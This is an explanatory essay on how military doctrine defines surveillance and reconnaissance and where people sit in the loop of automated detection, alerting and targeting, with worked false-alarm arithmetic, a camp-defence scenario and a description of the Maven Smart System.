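# Military surveillance, reconnaissance and human control over their automation

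## What doctrine means by surveillance and reconnaissance

Military manuals distinguish surveillance from reconnaissance as ways of gathering information about enemies, places and populations. Surveillance is the systematic observation of an area, a person or a thing over time, usually without approaching or provoking it. For example, a coastal radar may scan a strait for months. It stays in place whatever passes, and its crew does not know in advance which ship will matter. Reconnaissance is a mission of limited duration that a commander orders to obtain specific information. A patrol might drive to a river to find out whether a bridge can bear tanks, and return once it knows.

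Software now does some of the work in both surveillance and reconnaissance. It can pick out ships in radar returns and vehicles in drone video before anyone has looked at either. This raises the question of how much of the work machines may do alone, and at which step a person has to look, judge or approve, especially when the information may lead to an attack. One answer is to leave surveillance to machines and keep a person involved in reconnaissance that may lead to a strike, but this works only if there is a firm line between the two activities. Such a line might be found in doctrine, the published guidance that armed forces use to plan and train, but military writers have drawn it less firmly than the examples of the radar and the patrol suggest.

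### Four pairs of definitions

The U.S. Army's *FM 34-2-1* (1991), the oldest of the four sources compared here, draws the bluntest distinction between surveillance and reconnaissance. It is a field manual for the intelligence officers of brigades and battalions, titled *TTPs For Reconnaissance And Surveillance And Intelligence Support To Counterreconnaissance* (TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures). Its chapter on terms describes surveillance as passive, with soldiers systematically observing a specified area from a fixed, concealed position. Reconnaissance is active and seeks out enemy positions, obstacles and routes, using stealth because movement draws attention. A planning example later in the chapter shows how a staff might choose between them. Seismic-acoustic sensors, which pick up vibration and sound, might be enough at a road junction where the staff expects a company of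 motorised infantry, but the staff might need a foot patrol to find a platoon dug in somewhere across a wider area.

In the same manual's glossary, the U.S. Army printed the formal definitions that the Defense Department and NATO shared. Surveillance is the systematic observation of areas, places, persons or things "by visual, aural, electronic, photographic, or other means". Reconnaissance is a mission to obtain information about an enemy's activities and resources, or data about the weather, waters or ground of a particular area. The formal definition of surveillance does not include passivity, concealment or a fixed position, which were part of the Army's own explanation.

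Sixteen years later, the U.S. Air Force's *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Operations* (2007) repeated the joint definitions and added an airman's interpretation, which distinguishes the two by how long they last. Surveillance is sustained and needs a collector, or a series of collectors, with a long dwell time (the time a sensor can stay on its subject). Reconnaissance is transitory, so the collector gathers information for a specified period and does not dwell over the target. By this interpretation, a jet that photographs an airfield in one pass is doing reconnaissance, while a drone that circles it all day is doing surveillance.

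The U.S. Army's *Information Collection* (FM 3-55, 2012) gives the fullest treatment. It describes reconnaissance as a focused effort that actively collects information against specific targets for a specified time, and surveillance as the work of "tiered and layered technical assets". The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (JDN 1/23, 2023) follows NATO's joint doctrine and emphasizes how observation is directed. It describes reconnaissance as observation directed in time, in space and across the electromagnetic spectrum to obtain specific data for a specific purpose. Surveillance is systematic observation of a wide area or of a single location, object or actor.

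| Source | Activity | Duration | Objective | Active or passive | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army, 1991 | Surveillance | Not stated | A specified area or areas | Passive | Observation from a fixed, concealed position |
| | Reconnaissance | Not stated | Enemy positions, obstacles, routes | Active | Movement with stealth |
| U.S. Air Force, 2007 | Surveillance | Sustained, with long dwell | Areas, places, persons or things | Not stated | One collector or a series, by sight, sound, electronics, photography or otherwise |
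| | Reconnaissance | Transitory, for a specified time | Enemy activities and resources, or features of an area | Not stated | Visual observation or other detection, by a collector that does not dwell |
| U.S. Army, 2012 | Surveillance | Temporary or continuous | The same area, until something appears there | Often passive | Layered technical sensors |
| | Reconnaissance | A specified time | A stated reconnaissance objective | Active; may involve fighting | Mainly people, with sensors added |
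| UK Ministry of Defence, 2023 | Surveillance | Not stated | A wide area, or one location, object or actor | Not stated | Visual, electronic, photographic or other |
| | Reconnaissance | Directed in time | Specific data for a specific purpose | Not stated | Visual observation or other detection |

Only the Air Force distinguishes surveillance from reconnaissance mainly by duration, and only the Army classes one as active and the other as passive. The most consistent difference across the table is the objective. As the U.S. Army described it in 2012, units on reconnaissance look for specific information by checking different locations in turn, while units on surveillance watch the same area and wait for information to emerge. This distinction fits both the patrol and the radar, regardless of how long either takes or whether a person or a machine does the looking.

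### Is surveillance "passive and continuous"?

Doctrine only partly supports the distinction between passive, continuous surveillance and active, brief reconnaissance. The U.S. Army wrote in 2012, "Often surveillance is passive and may be continuous", which makes neither trait a requirement. Its manual lists four types of surveillance. Zone surveillance covers an extended region within set boundaries, area surveillance covers a town or a ridgeline, and point surveillance covers a single structure, person or object. Network surveillance follows the connections among people, organisations and infrastructure. The Army describes the first three as "temporary or continuous" observation.

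A surveillance task can have a definite end, as a patrol does, but doctrine calls for continuous watching until then. Staffs choose named areas of interest, which are places where they expect to see something that answers one of the commander's questions. Once a unit begins watching such a place, it continues until it completes the mission or a higher commander calls it off.

The unhedged descriptions of surveillance as "passive" and "continuous" come from two older sources. The Army used "passive" in 1991. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Reconnaissance, Surveillance, and Target Acquisition Support for Joint Operations* (1993) says that missions may require both "continuous surveillance and as-required reconnaissance". Combining the two words into one definition makes a stronger claim than the Army's 2012 wording.

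The manual contrasts "passive" surveillance with manoeuvre, in which a unit on reconnaissance moves towards what it wants to know about and may have to fight for the information. Engineers use the word differently. They call radar an active sensor because it transmits a signal and detects the echo, but the Army counts radar with wide coverage among the typical means of zone surveillance.

The formula is also unreliable for reconnaissance. The first of the Army's seven fundamentals of reconnaissance is to ensure that it is continuous, which means running missions before, during and after an operation. Each mission has its own objective and is therefore limited, but the effort as a whole can continue without pause, as the radar does. A rule that gave long tasks to machines and short ones to people would therefore divide both surveillance and reconnaissance between them.

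### The forms of reconnaissance and "the human dynamic"

The 2012 manual divides reconnaissance into four forms. Route reconnaissance covers a road, railway or cross-country corridor and the ground from which an enemy could interfere with movement along it. Zone reconnaissance gathers detailed information on all the routes, obstacles, terrain and enemy forces within set boundaries, and suits situations the commander knows little about. Area reconnaissance covers a smaller place, such as a town or a wood, so it is faster. Reconnaissance in force is a deliberate combat operation, usually by a battalion or larger force, that attacks an enemy to test its strength and reactions. The U.S. Army's *Reconnaissance and Security Operations* (2015) added special reconnaissance as a fifth form.

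The patrol at the bridge could be on a route reconnaissance or an area reconnaissance. A route reconnaissance reports, among other things, bridge classifications, the ratings that tell a commander how much weight a bridge will carry. If the commander wants to know only about the bridge, the mission is an area reconnaissance, since the Army allows an "area" to be a single point and gives a bridge as its example.

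Commanders also set a mission's tempo. They may want a rapid mission that answers a few key questions or a deliberate one that answers many. They may accept that the enemy will see the unit, or insist on stealth, which takes longer and often means going on foot. A commander who is told that an area has no enemy in it may order a unit to move fast and report only the obstacles that would seriously slow the force behind it. These are all decisions about how much uncertainty to accept, and a person makes them before observation begins.

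The U.S. Army wrote in the manual that reconnaissance "primarily relies on the human dynamic rather than technical means". The sentence comes from a passage about how units gather information. They go on foot, in vehicles or by air, and can add sensors to any of the three. They can watch passively, use technical equipment, talk to people, or fight. The human contribution comes from a scout who sees that the far bank is too soft for tanks, or who asks a local leader when the last convoy crossed. The sentence does not address who approves an attack, so in context it gives no doctrinal reason to keep a person in charge wherever reconnaissance may end in a strike.

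The sentence describes how army units mostly did reconnaissance in 2012 and is not a rule. In the preface, the Army calls the manual's contents "descriptive, not prescriptive or restrictive". If drones had since taken over most of the units' scouting, the sentence would be out of date, but the units would not have violated it.

### The ISR label and the current texts

Names for the combined activity have changed more than the definitions of its parts. In 1991 the Army used R&S (reconnaissance and surveillance), and its glossary also included RISTA, which adds intelligence and target acquisition. The Joint Chiefs used RSTA (reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition) in 1993. By 2007 the joint term was ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), which the Defense Department defined as an activity that synchronises sensors with the systems that process their data and pass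 on the results, in direct support of operations. The U.S. Air Force said that people often refer to the three together, although each serves a different purpose.

In 2012 the Army replaced the label ISR with "information collection" for its own use. The new term covers reconnaissance, surveillance, security operations (which protect a force from surprise) and intelligence operations. The U.S. Air Force kept ISR. The joint definition in its *Intelligence* (2023) has gained a second sense, in which ISR means the organisations or assets that do the work. The Air Force also ranks ISR below intelligence. ISR yields information and data, which analysts then turn into intelligence. NATO uses the term "joint ISR", which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as a set of capabilities for every step from tasking a sensor to disseminating the results.

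The U.S. definitions of surveillance and reconnaissance have hardly changed. The U.S. Army's *Operational Terms*, a dictionary whose current edition replaced that of March 2021, uses the Defense Department's wording. Its definition of surveillance matches the 1991 glossary almost word for word, with "cyberspace" added to the places one can observe. Its definition of reconnaissance replaces "potential enemy" with "adversary" and adds "other characteristics" to the features of an area, which already included weather, waters and ground. For reconnaissance in force, it cites *Tactics* (2023), the Army's main manual on ground combat, which replaced two manuals from 2013. The term still means an operation to discover or test an enemy's strength, dispositions and reactions.

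NATO's wording, as the UK Ministry of Defence relayed it in January 2023, is broader. Surveillance now extends across the information environment and across "cognitive, physical and virtual dimensions". Reconnaissance also supports audience analysis, the study of groups whose behaviour affects an operation. The ministry calls its note exploratory and warns that some of the ideas in it are not yet fully agreed.

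None of these versions of the definition specifies who or what observes, so any rule on automation has to come from another source. "Other means" and "other detection methods" can include both a soldier with binoculars and a camera linked to object-detection software. The Army wrote in 2012 that both soldiers and systems can perform surveillance, and the UK ministry allows either people or machines to process the data, depending on its kind.

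### Where the two activities overlap

Surveillance and reconnaissance overlap partly by design. According to the U.S. Army, a unit can carry out surveillance as a stand-alone mission or as one task within a reconnaissance mission, particularly area reconnaissance. A patrol that finds an enemy company is supposed to keep contact with it, preferably through surveillance combined with stealth. Commanders also use surveillance to decide where reconnaissance is worth the risk, and a surveillance aircraft may detect signs of enemy activity that prompt a reconnaissance mission. Soldiers call this cueing, which means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor, or a person, to look more closely.

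Even the difference in objective has exceptions. Surveillance assets may also receive orders to answer specific questions, and staffs choose where to watch based on questions the commander has already asked. Surveillance of a single object is normal too. When the Army tracks a person, it calls this point surveillance, with the person as the "point" wherever he or she goes.

The same bridge can be the subject of reconnaissance or surveillance, depending on the task. A patrol that measures how much weight it can bear is doing reconnaissance. A camera trained on it for a week to record who crosses is doing point surveillance. An analyst who works out how a district's markets depend on it is doing network surveillance, for which the U.S. Army's examples include bridges. Special reconnaissance includes both activities by definition, since the Army describes it as "reconnaissance and surveillance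 actions" that special operations forces carry out in hostile or politically sensitive places.

A drone can switch between surveillance and reconnaissance within an hour, with the same camera and crew. Suppose it circles a road junction for forty minutes while its crew waits to see what comes, which is surveillance. A column of lorries turns off towards the river, and headquarters wants to know whether the ford there is passable. The crew flies the drone down to look, which is reconnaissance, reports that the water is too high, and returns to the junction to resume surveillance. The camera's software may have run unchanged throughout, and only the crew's orders changed. The Air Force similarly wrote in 2007 that its aircraft and sensors are not inherently strategic, operational or tactical, since commanders can use them at any level. A restriction on automated reconnaissance would have to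 apply to the order, and someone would have to notice each time the order changed.

### Strikes in the definitions and around them

No version of either definition above contains the word "strike" or "attack", or any condition on what may happen to the information afterwards. "Reconnaissance that may lead to a strike" is therefore a narrower category than reconnaissance, and the definitions do not describe it. Most of what the bridge patrol does will never lead to an attack, but the radar over the strait may supply a missile's target position.

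The manuals link both surveillance and reconnaissance to targeting. In 1991 the U.S. Army told intelligence officers that collected information gives commanders targeting data for destroying enemy weapons and units. In 2012 an Army manual listed detecting, tracking and assessing key targets among the characteristics of effective surveillance. The same manual describes engagement criteria for reconnaissance, which are the minimum thresholds for using lethal or nonlethal means. Through these criteria, a commander decides before a reconnaissance unit leaves which targets it should engage itself and which it should hand to others.

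The UK note is the most explicit and lists three outputs for ISR: support to operations, support to intelligence and support to targeting. Support to targeting can be direct, as when an ISR crew passes coordinates in near real time or designates a target precisely enough for a given weapon, or indirect, as when information goes through the intelligence staff first. The UK Ministry of Defence applies this to ISR as a whole, without separate rules for surveillance and reconnaissance. The U.S. Air Force likewise treats intelligence, including the ISR work of finding, fixing and tracking, as a critical part of all six steps in its targeting process. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, still cites the joint intelligence manual JP 2-0 and says that intelligence may support planning for follow-on strikes.

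Strike coordination and reconnaissance combines the two in one mission. The U.S. Army's dictionary defines it as a flight to detect targets and to coordinate or carry out either attack or reconnaissance on them, so a crew can look for targets and attack them in the same sortie. It best fits the worry about reconnaissance and strikes, but it is only one of many kinds of mission.

### In, on and out of the loop

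If the name of the activity does not determine where the person belongs, we need to describe the person's place directly. There are three usual terms for this, and the example of the strait can illustrate the first two.

A human is *in* the loop when the machine cannot complete a step until a person acts. For example, software at a radar station marks a contact as suspicious, but an operator must confirm it before the station reports it. A human is *on* the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In this case, the software sends every suspicious contact straight to the fleet's shared map. The operator can withdraw the wrong ones, but they stay on the map if the operator is slow or busy.

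A human is *out of* the loop when the machine completes the step and no person can intervene in it. What the U.S. Army calls a precision smart munition comes close, because it autonomously searches for, detects, classifies, selects and engages a target. The Army notes that the munition's ability to discriminate between targets is limited. If the crew cannot recall it after launch, nobody is in or on the loop when it selects a target, although a person did decide to fire it and into which area.

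That last example is a reason to apply the terms to single steps rather than whole systems. A drone may hold its course unattended, send alerts about vehicles while an operator watches, and release a weapon only when a person commands it. The human is then out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop during the same flight. The terms also describe only what a person can do. An operator who confirms every contact within a second of seeing it is in the loop by definition, however little they check.

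## How an automated alert reaches an analyst

The UK Ministry of Defence divides ISR into five steps. Staff decide what to look for and which sensor to use (task). The sensor gathers raw data (collect). People or machines then turn the data into a usable form (process), work out what it means (exploit) and make the result available to others (disseminate). Units may run the steps in sequence, all at once or separately, and if the meaning is still unclear after the exploit step, a sensor often collects more data.

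In the earlier example of the coastal radar over the strait, suppose headquarters is worried about ships that loiter above an undersea cable. The ship and its movements are invented, but the steps come from the ministry.

### From a request to a verdict

The headquarters first asks for coverage of the cable. Staff check that the request comes from someone entitled to make it, that no earlier mission has answered it and that a sensor could answer it. They then rank it by the commander's priorities. There are rarely enough sensors for every request, so collection managers assign them in order of rank until none are left. The remaining requests wait for the next planning cycle or go to a higher headquarters.

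The cable is on the list, and the staff assign the radar to it. Before the mission, they also agree how sensors and units will respond to a detection, an arrangement the ministry calls a "contract". In the ministry's example, a radar platform warns a protected site of anything approaching within 5 kilometres, and a video aircraft then investigates. At the strait, a drone will inspect any ship that stops within 2 kilometres of the cable. People have therefore decided what counts as an event before the radar detects anything.

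The radar receives an echo at two in the morning. The ministry separates four levels of knowledge about the object that caused it. Detection means determining that something is there. Recognition means telling broadly what it is, such as a motor vehicle. Classification narrows that down to, say, a car, and identification gives the make and model. The radar has only detected the object, and reaching the later levels may require a camera.

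Software that classifies objects usually gives each possible answer a confidence score. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) shows how unclear these scores can be. Its authors, who work for the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute, chose a photograph of a whaling ship as their example. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they treat as a rather civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. The ship's harpoon had raised the military score. In their scenario, a submarine officer receives a warning that the software cannot decide, zooms in and recognises the harpoon.

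A score of 28% would mean that the software is right 28 times in 100 only if someone had tested it on a large number of known ships and found that its scores matched how often it was right.

A single echo cannot show that a ship has stopped, so software joins successive detections into a track, which records the ship's course and speed. If two fishing boats pass close together, the software can confuse them and assign each boat the other's history.

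The software then compares the track with a rule or with normal activity. A rule might close a zone to all traffic. Normal activity is harder to specify. Analysts call a model of it a pattern of life, which describes how things usually move in a given place at a given hour. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the U.S. government, is building such models. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its ASPEN programme is meant to monitor known behaviour at known locations and to search for unknown behaviour at unknown ones. Departures from a pattern of life are often innocent, as when a ship stops above a cable because its engine has failed.

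This ship stops 1.2 kilometres from the cable, which meets the condition, so the software issues an alert. It gives the alert a high priority because the ship is close and does not usually stop there. An analyst opens the alert and calls up the drone's video. She can then dismiss the alert, hold it until she has more information, or confirm it.

The analyst's main contribution is context. In the ministry's example, an operator sees a tank moving south and knows that friendly troops are a kilometre further south. He can conclude that the tank is advancing on them, is within weapons range and is a threat. The ministry expects machines to take over some of this reasoning, such as working out when a moving target will come within range.

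If the analyst confirms the alert, she may send a report to headquarters. If the ship belongs to an enemy, she may instead send a target nomination, a proposal for attack that still needs someone else's approval. The ministry also allows for automated dissemination, in which computers publish and send alerts without human interaction, so some information may reach a commander before any analyst has judged it. An analyst's verdict can be useful even when the alert was false. Rear Admiral Michael Baker told a conference in June 2026 that computer vision helps NGA analysts choose which images to look at, and that the agency feeds their observations back into its AI systems, according to the trade news outlet MeriTalk.

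### Who receives the alert, and what if nobody answers?

Routing rules determine who receives an alert. The simplest assign alerts by region, so one desk might cover the northern half of a strait and another the southern half. Others assign them by object type, sending alerts about suspected submarines to specialists and those about drifting fishing boats to the coastguard. An urgent alert might interrupt what the analyst is doing, while a routine one joins a queue. A rule might also hold back a low-confidence detection until another sensor has observed the same area.

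Security clearance complicates all of these. Suppose an intercepted radio message helped to trigger the alert. The crew of the nearest patrol boat may need the ship's position at once but not be cleared to know about the intercept. The ministry wants everyone with the necessary clearance to be able to find every output, and each output to be traceable to its source even when the source must stay hidden. The crew would therefore receive a position, a time and a reference that cleared staff could use to find the intercept.

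The ministry also distinguishes ways of delivering information. The originator can send it to specific users or broadcast it to everyone on a network, and can push it to them or store it for them to pull. Users can subscribe to a feed, and "smart" dissemination matches material to people based on what they have used before. Each method can fail in its own way. A broadcast reaches more people who might notice something, but each may assume that someone else is dealing with it. A smart system may keep sending tanker alerts to an analyst who opens them, and leave her unaware of a new kind of ship.

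An alert can also go to another sensor, as in cueing. A cue usually comes with a time limit and under a contract, whereas a tip, in the ministry's terms, is a broadcast about a detection that obliges nobody to act. In the ministry's example, a possible enemy radio transmission leads to long-range images of the area, then airborne radar tracks movement out of it and cues an aircraft with a video camera to identify what is moving. A person does not have to be involved in every handover. NGA lists "systems, collectors and analysts" as recipients of its automated alerts, and its director told Congress that the agency was using automated modelling to prompt new collection (Whitworth (2025), in *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*).

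There should be a rule for what happens when nobody answers an alert. The software can let the alert lapse, repeat it more insistently, send it to someone else or carry out the next step itself. At the strait, an unanswered alert might go to the duty officer after three minutes and to headquarters after ten. The ministry requires something similar for urgent changes to a mission under way. Standing procedures must set out when a collection manager has to pass a decision up the chain of command, and to whom.

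Suppose instead that the drone takes off by itself after three minutes of silence. The operator has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for that step, because his silence now has the same effect as his consent. That may be acceptable for a drone with a camera. Applying the same timer to a target nomination would be a much larger decision, even though it might be the same setting in the software.

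### Ten thousand tracks, ten that matter

The number of alerts depends more on how rare the events are than on how good the detector is. In another invented example, the radar follows 10,000 tracks a day, and 10 of them matter. The detector catches 95% of those 10 and also flags 1% of the harmless tracks (its false alarm rate).

- Real alerts: 95% of 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 1% of 9,990 = 99.9
- All alerts: 109.4, of which 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = 9% are real

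A false alarm rate of 1% therefore produces a queue in which 91% of the alerts are false. The rate is the chance that a harmless ship triggers an alert, but the analyst wants to know the chance that an alert is real. At three minutes per alert, she spends about 5.5 hours a day checking them. The detector also misses one real event every two days.

The headquarters can add a second sensor, such as the drone's camera, and show the analyst only the alerts it confirms. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, the analyst sees 8.55 real alerts and 5 false ones a day. About 63% of these 13.5 or so alerts are real, and reviewing them all takes about 41 minutes. But the second sensor also rejects almost one real event a day, which raises the total missed from 0.5 to 1.45.

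Changing the detector's threshold, the score above which it issues an alert, involves the same trade-off. The table adds two invented settings, one more sensitive and one less. To compare missed events with wasted effort, it counts each missed event as 10 hours of analyst time, then as 100.

| Setting | Alerts a day | Real | Analyst hours | Events missed a day | Total cost if a miss costs 10 hours | Total cost if a miss costs 100 hours |
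|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (catches 99%, 5% false alarm rate) | 509 | 2% | 25.5 | 0.1 | 26.5 | 35.5 |
| Middle threshold (95%, 1%) | 109 | 9% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 55.5 |
| High threshold (80%, 0.1%) | 18 | 44% | 0.9 | 2 | 20.9 | 200.9 |
| Middle threshold, then a second sensor | 13.5 | 63% | 0.7 | 1.45 | 15.2 | 145.7 |

If missing an event is judged as bad as losing 10 hours of analyst time, the middle threshold is best. At 100 hours, the low threshold is best, even though 98% of its alerts are false and it needs more than three analysts working eight-hour shifts. The low threshold takes 20 more hours a day than the middle one and catches 0.4 more events, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is as bad as losing more than 50 hours. Missing a cut cable would probably be that bad, but missing a fishing boat in the wrong zone would not. Someone has to decide how bad a miss is,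 because the detector's properties can't determine it, and that decision affects which alerts reach the analyst.

The second sensor is more useful for sorting alerts than for discarding them. The analyst would begin with the 13.5 alerts it confirmed and review the other 96 when she had time. Only about 1% of those are real, but she could still find the event that the filter would have removed. However, her total workload would return to 5.5 hours.

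All of this assumes that the sensors err independently, which may not be true. A patch of rough water could produce a false echo on the radar and an ambiguous shape on the camera, and two programs trained on the same photographs may confuse the same ships. If the second sensor wrongly confirms half of the radar's false alerts instead of 5%, the analyst receives about 58 alerts a day, of which 15% are real. If it confirms all of them, she receives 108, of which 8% are real. That is slightly worse than having no second sensor, because the second sensor still discards some real events.

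Testing the two sensors separately would not show whether the same tracks fool both. A camera with a 5% error rate would make about 500 mistakes across all 9,990 harmless tracks, and these could include all 100 tracks that fooled the radar. Testers would have to run the camera on the radar's false alarms. Shared misses matter less in this arrangement because the camera never checks a ship that the radar misses. They would matter if the headquarters relied on the camera to find ships the radar had overlooked.

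The ministry's remedy is "layering", the use of different kinds of sensor on the same target. A tank is visible to a camera, gives off heat, may transmit by radio and shows up on one type of radar when it moves and on another when it is still. A headquarters with access to all the observations can then raise or lower its confidence. The ministry calls this step correlation, a confusing name because the step works best when the errors are statistically uncorrelated. It also warns against circular reporting, in which information from one source comes back by another route and looks like confirmation.

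### A camp, a truck and some children

Anneken and colleagues apply the two-sensor arrangement to the defence of a military camp. They describe a scenario with mock-up screens and argue that existing methods could support it. They do not report a trial, so the design has no measured detection or false alarm rates.

Two security perimeters surround the camp. An aircraft carries a wide-area motion imagery sensor, a camera system that covers several square kilometres at once. People and vehicles look tiny in its images, so the software detects them by their movement and can classify them only roughly, mostly by size. It joins the detections into tracks and looks for tracks that enter a restricted zone or depart from the usual pattern of life.

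An officer watches a grey map on which suspicious tracks stand out in colour. In the scenario, the software raises two alerts at once. It has labelled a track south of the camp as a fast-moving vehicle, and several tracks to the east as a group of people approaching the inner perimeter. Small windows show live imagery of both, and a panel shows the threat analysis, the software's confidence and the features that contributed most, such as speed and direction. The system has already sent the guards a message to stand by, without waiting for the officer.

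The officer clicks on the group. The software has identified them as people with high confidence, but it is less certain what they are doing. "Playing" and "running" have similar scores, and "digging" is lower but still possible. The system displays a message that the group is too far away and more information is needed. The officer activates two cameras that can turn and zoom, and the system points them at the two events. Meanwhile, the vehicle turns onto the road to the camp. Its window on the screen blinks red until the officer clicks to acknowledge the change, and the system logs the click.

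The close-ups show that the people in the east are children playing, so the system recommends that the officer ask the local police to escort them away before they reach the inner perimeter. The vehicle is a truck carrying armed people, so the system raises the threat level and recommends stronger countermeasures. In both cases the officer triggers and coordinates the response. He can also act before the system recommends anything, for example after a radio call that the software cannot access, or postpone a decision until he knows more.

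The alert about the children is a false alarm of the kind the base-rate calculation predicts. A sensor that detects little more than movement cannot distinguish children playing from people approaching on foot. The officer can correct the error with the second camera if he has time to look. He has time for two events, but if a market day produced forty, he would need to rank them by priority, and the children could remain labelled "a group of people approaching" for some time.

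People also shape the recommendations in advance. A rule engine produces them, and before the mission an engineer has to translate the rules of engagement and the camp's standard procedures into a form the engine can apply. If the engineer did not account for children when writing the rules, the officer might receive an unsuitable recommendation about them, along with an explanation of how the software reached it.

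Anneken and colleagues describe the officer as "the final and sole decision-maker", and their design supports this for countermeasures. For the standby notice, however, he is at most on the loop. They also argue that the enforced clicks and the log ensure that decisions were informed. A log can prove that the officer clicked and when, but not that he understood what was on the screen. Experiments are needed to find out whether people examine alerts before accepting them.

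### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is in service and much larger than the imagined camp. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to military units. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public account of it. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole programme, which includes separate software for recognising targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see and use the results, and the data company Palantir is its main software contractor.

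The platform collects data from many sources, which can include drone video, satellite radar, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected 179 of them in 2024, and CSIS's industry sources say the number has since grown. CSIS's summary of Palantir's documentation lists six baseline capabilities: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning and execution, computer-vision detections, machine-assisted disclosure and generative AI.

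In outline, computer-vision models search live satellite or drone imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then reviews and validates the software's label. In the Defense Department's demonstrations, a user selects the detected target, and the platform lists nearby aircraft or weapons that could strike it. A recommendation algorithm can rank these options, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can answer questions about the situation and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

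The platform broadcasts detections to the whole staff but restricts who can have access. Once software has processed a satellite image, the detections appear as a live layer for everyone on the staff, according to the US Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The artillery's intelligence officer therefore sees a possible missile launcher at the same time as the imagery analysts, who may not have checked it yet. Under an agreement of 1 October 2026, all Marine Corps commands can obtain accounts, but only in the network domains where they have authorised access, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. For allies, the disclosure tool tracks the rules on sharing and automatically sends out the products that the rules permit.

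Before the platform, staff moved detections by hand between separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" of these systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Each transfer took time and allowed copying errors, but it also gave another person a chance to notice a problem with the detection. A single interface removes both the delay and that accidental check, so the analyst's validation of the yellow box now matters more.

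The published evidence is mainly about speed. In his testimony, Whitworth said that NGA's part of Maven had shortened targeting workflows by as much as 80%, and that in one exercise a targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes. CSIS cites an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. From such results, and from Palantir's documents and official demonstrations, CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". None of these figures measures rigour. Measuring it would require the kinds of numbers used in the example of the invented strait, namely how many yellow boxes appear in a day, how many are right, and how many real targets get no box.

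The time available for each box can be estimated. The system and its soldiers are meant to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the corps quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Shared equally among 20 people, that is one decision per person every 72 seconds. Many of these decisions would not involve judging alerts, and some would be trivial. But if they all took three minutes, as the alerts at the strait did, the cell would need 50 people.

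## The case for automating surveillance but not reconnaissance that may lead to strikes

The simplest rule about where people belong would follow doctrine's own division between surveillance and reconnaissance. At its strongest, the argument for this rule runs as follows:

1. Surveillance never stops and produces more than people can watch. Unless machines do most of the watching, nobody will.
2. Surveillance produces alerts. A false alert mainly costs attention, because someone looks again before anything else happens.
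3. A commander aims reconnaissance at a particular target at a particular time, often just before acting. That leaves less time for a second look, so an error can feed directly into an attack.
4. When an error can feed directly into an attack, someone must judge the finding and answer for that judgement.
5. Machines may therefore do surveillance unattended, but reconnaissance that may lead to a strike needs a person.

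This is an inference from doctrine. Several officers have defended parts of it, but none of those discussed below stated it in full.

### Officers who come close

The closest statement of this case is in *RAH-66 Comanche + Unmanned Aerial Vehicles = The Army's One-Two Punch* (2002), by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), an advocacy group that was promoting the Comanche, a planned armed scout helicopter. In the paper, drones loiter over enemy territory with long-dwell surveillance sensors, while the helicopter's crew does the reconnaissance, investigates whatever the drones overlooked, and chooses whether to attack. Major General John Curran, who commanded the Army's aviation centre, said in the paper that he saw no technology replacing crewed aircraft in aerial reconnaissance over the next 10 to 12 years. Brigadier General Michael Vane, a senior doctrine officer, said that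 the human eye and brain could still discriminate better than any sensor.

Both officers were talking about the technology of their time, and Curran's forecast extended to about 2014. Neither argued that a person should be accountable for the result even if sensors improved, an argument that would still hold with better software.

Brigadier General Robert Barrie, who ran the Army's aviation programmes, made a similar claim about a later helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft. He said that existing technology required a human in the loop aboard the aircraft for the decisions involved in forward reconnaissance, as Host reported in *US Army insists on human-piloted rotorcraft for armed reconnaissance mission*. But he expected drones to take on a larger share of the mission.

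The Army cancelled that helicopter in February 2024. General Randy George, then its chief of staff, said in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Aviation Investment Rebalance* (2024) that the war in Ukraine showed aerial reconnaissance "has fundamentally changed". Two months later the Army was still working out how a network of drones would fill the gap, Judson reported in *Army officials question plan for future attack reconnaissance* (2024). The Army has since wavered over drones too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ousted George in April 2026, and the Army is now phasing out a drone assault battalion that was one of George's signature projects, according to The Wall Street Journal's *New Drone Unit to Be Phased Out*.

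These decisions are a poor guide to who should judge what a reconnaissance mission finds, because an uncrewed aircraft can have a human in the loop. If the Army moves a crew from a cockpit to a ground station, someone still watches the video and decides what to do about it.

Cook (2021), a Canadian air force colonel, gives better support for two of the premises in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations*. He cites a 2014 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that analysts had access to as little as 5% of ISR data. He also cites Robert Cardillo, a former NGA director, who said the agency would need 8 million more analysts to go through 20 years of expected video with its existing methods. Both figures are old, but a shortfall that large would be hard to close by hiring.

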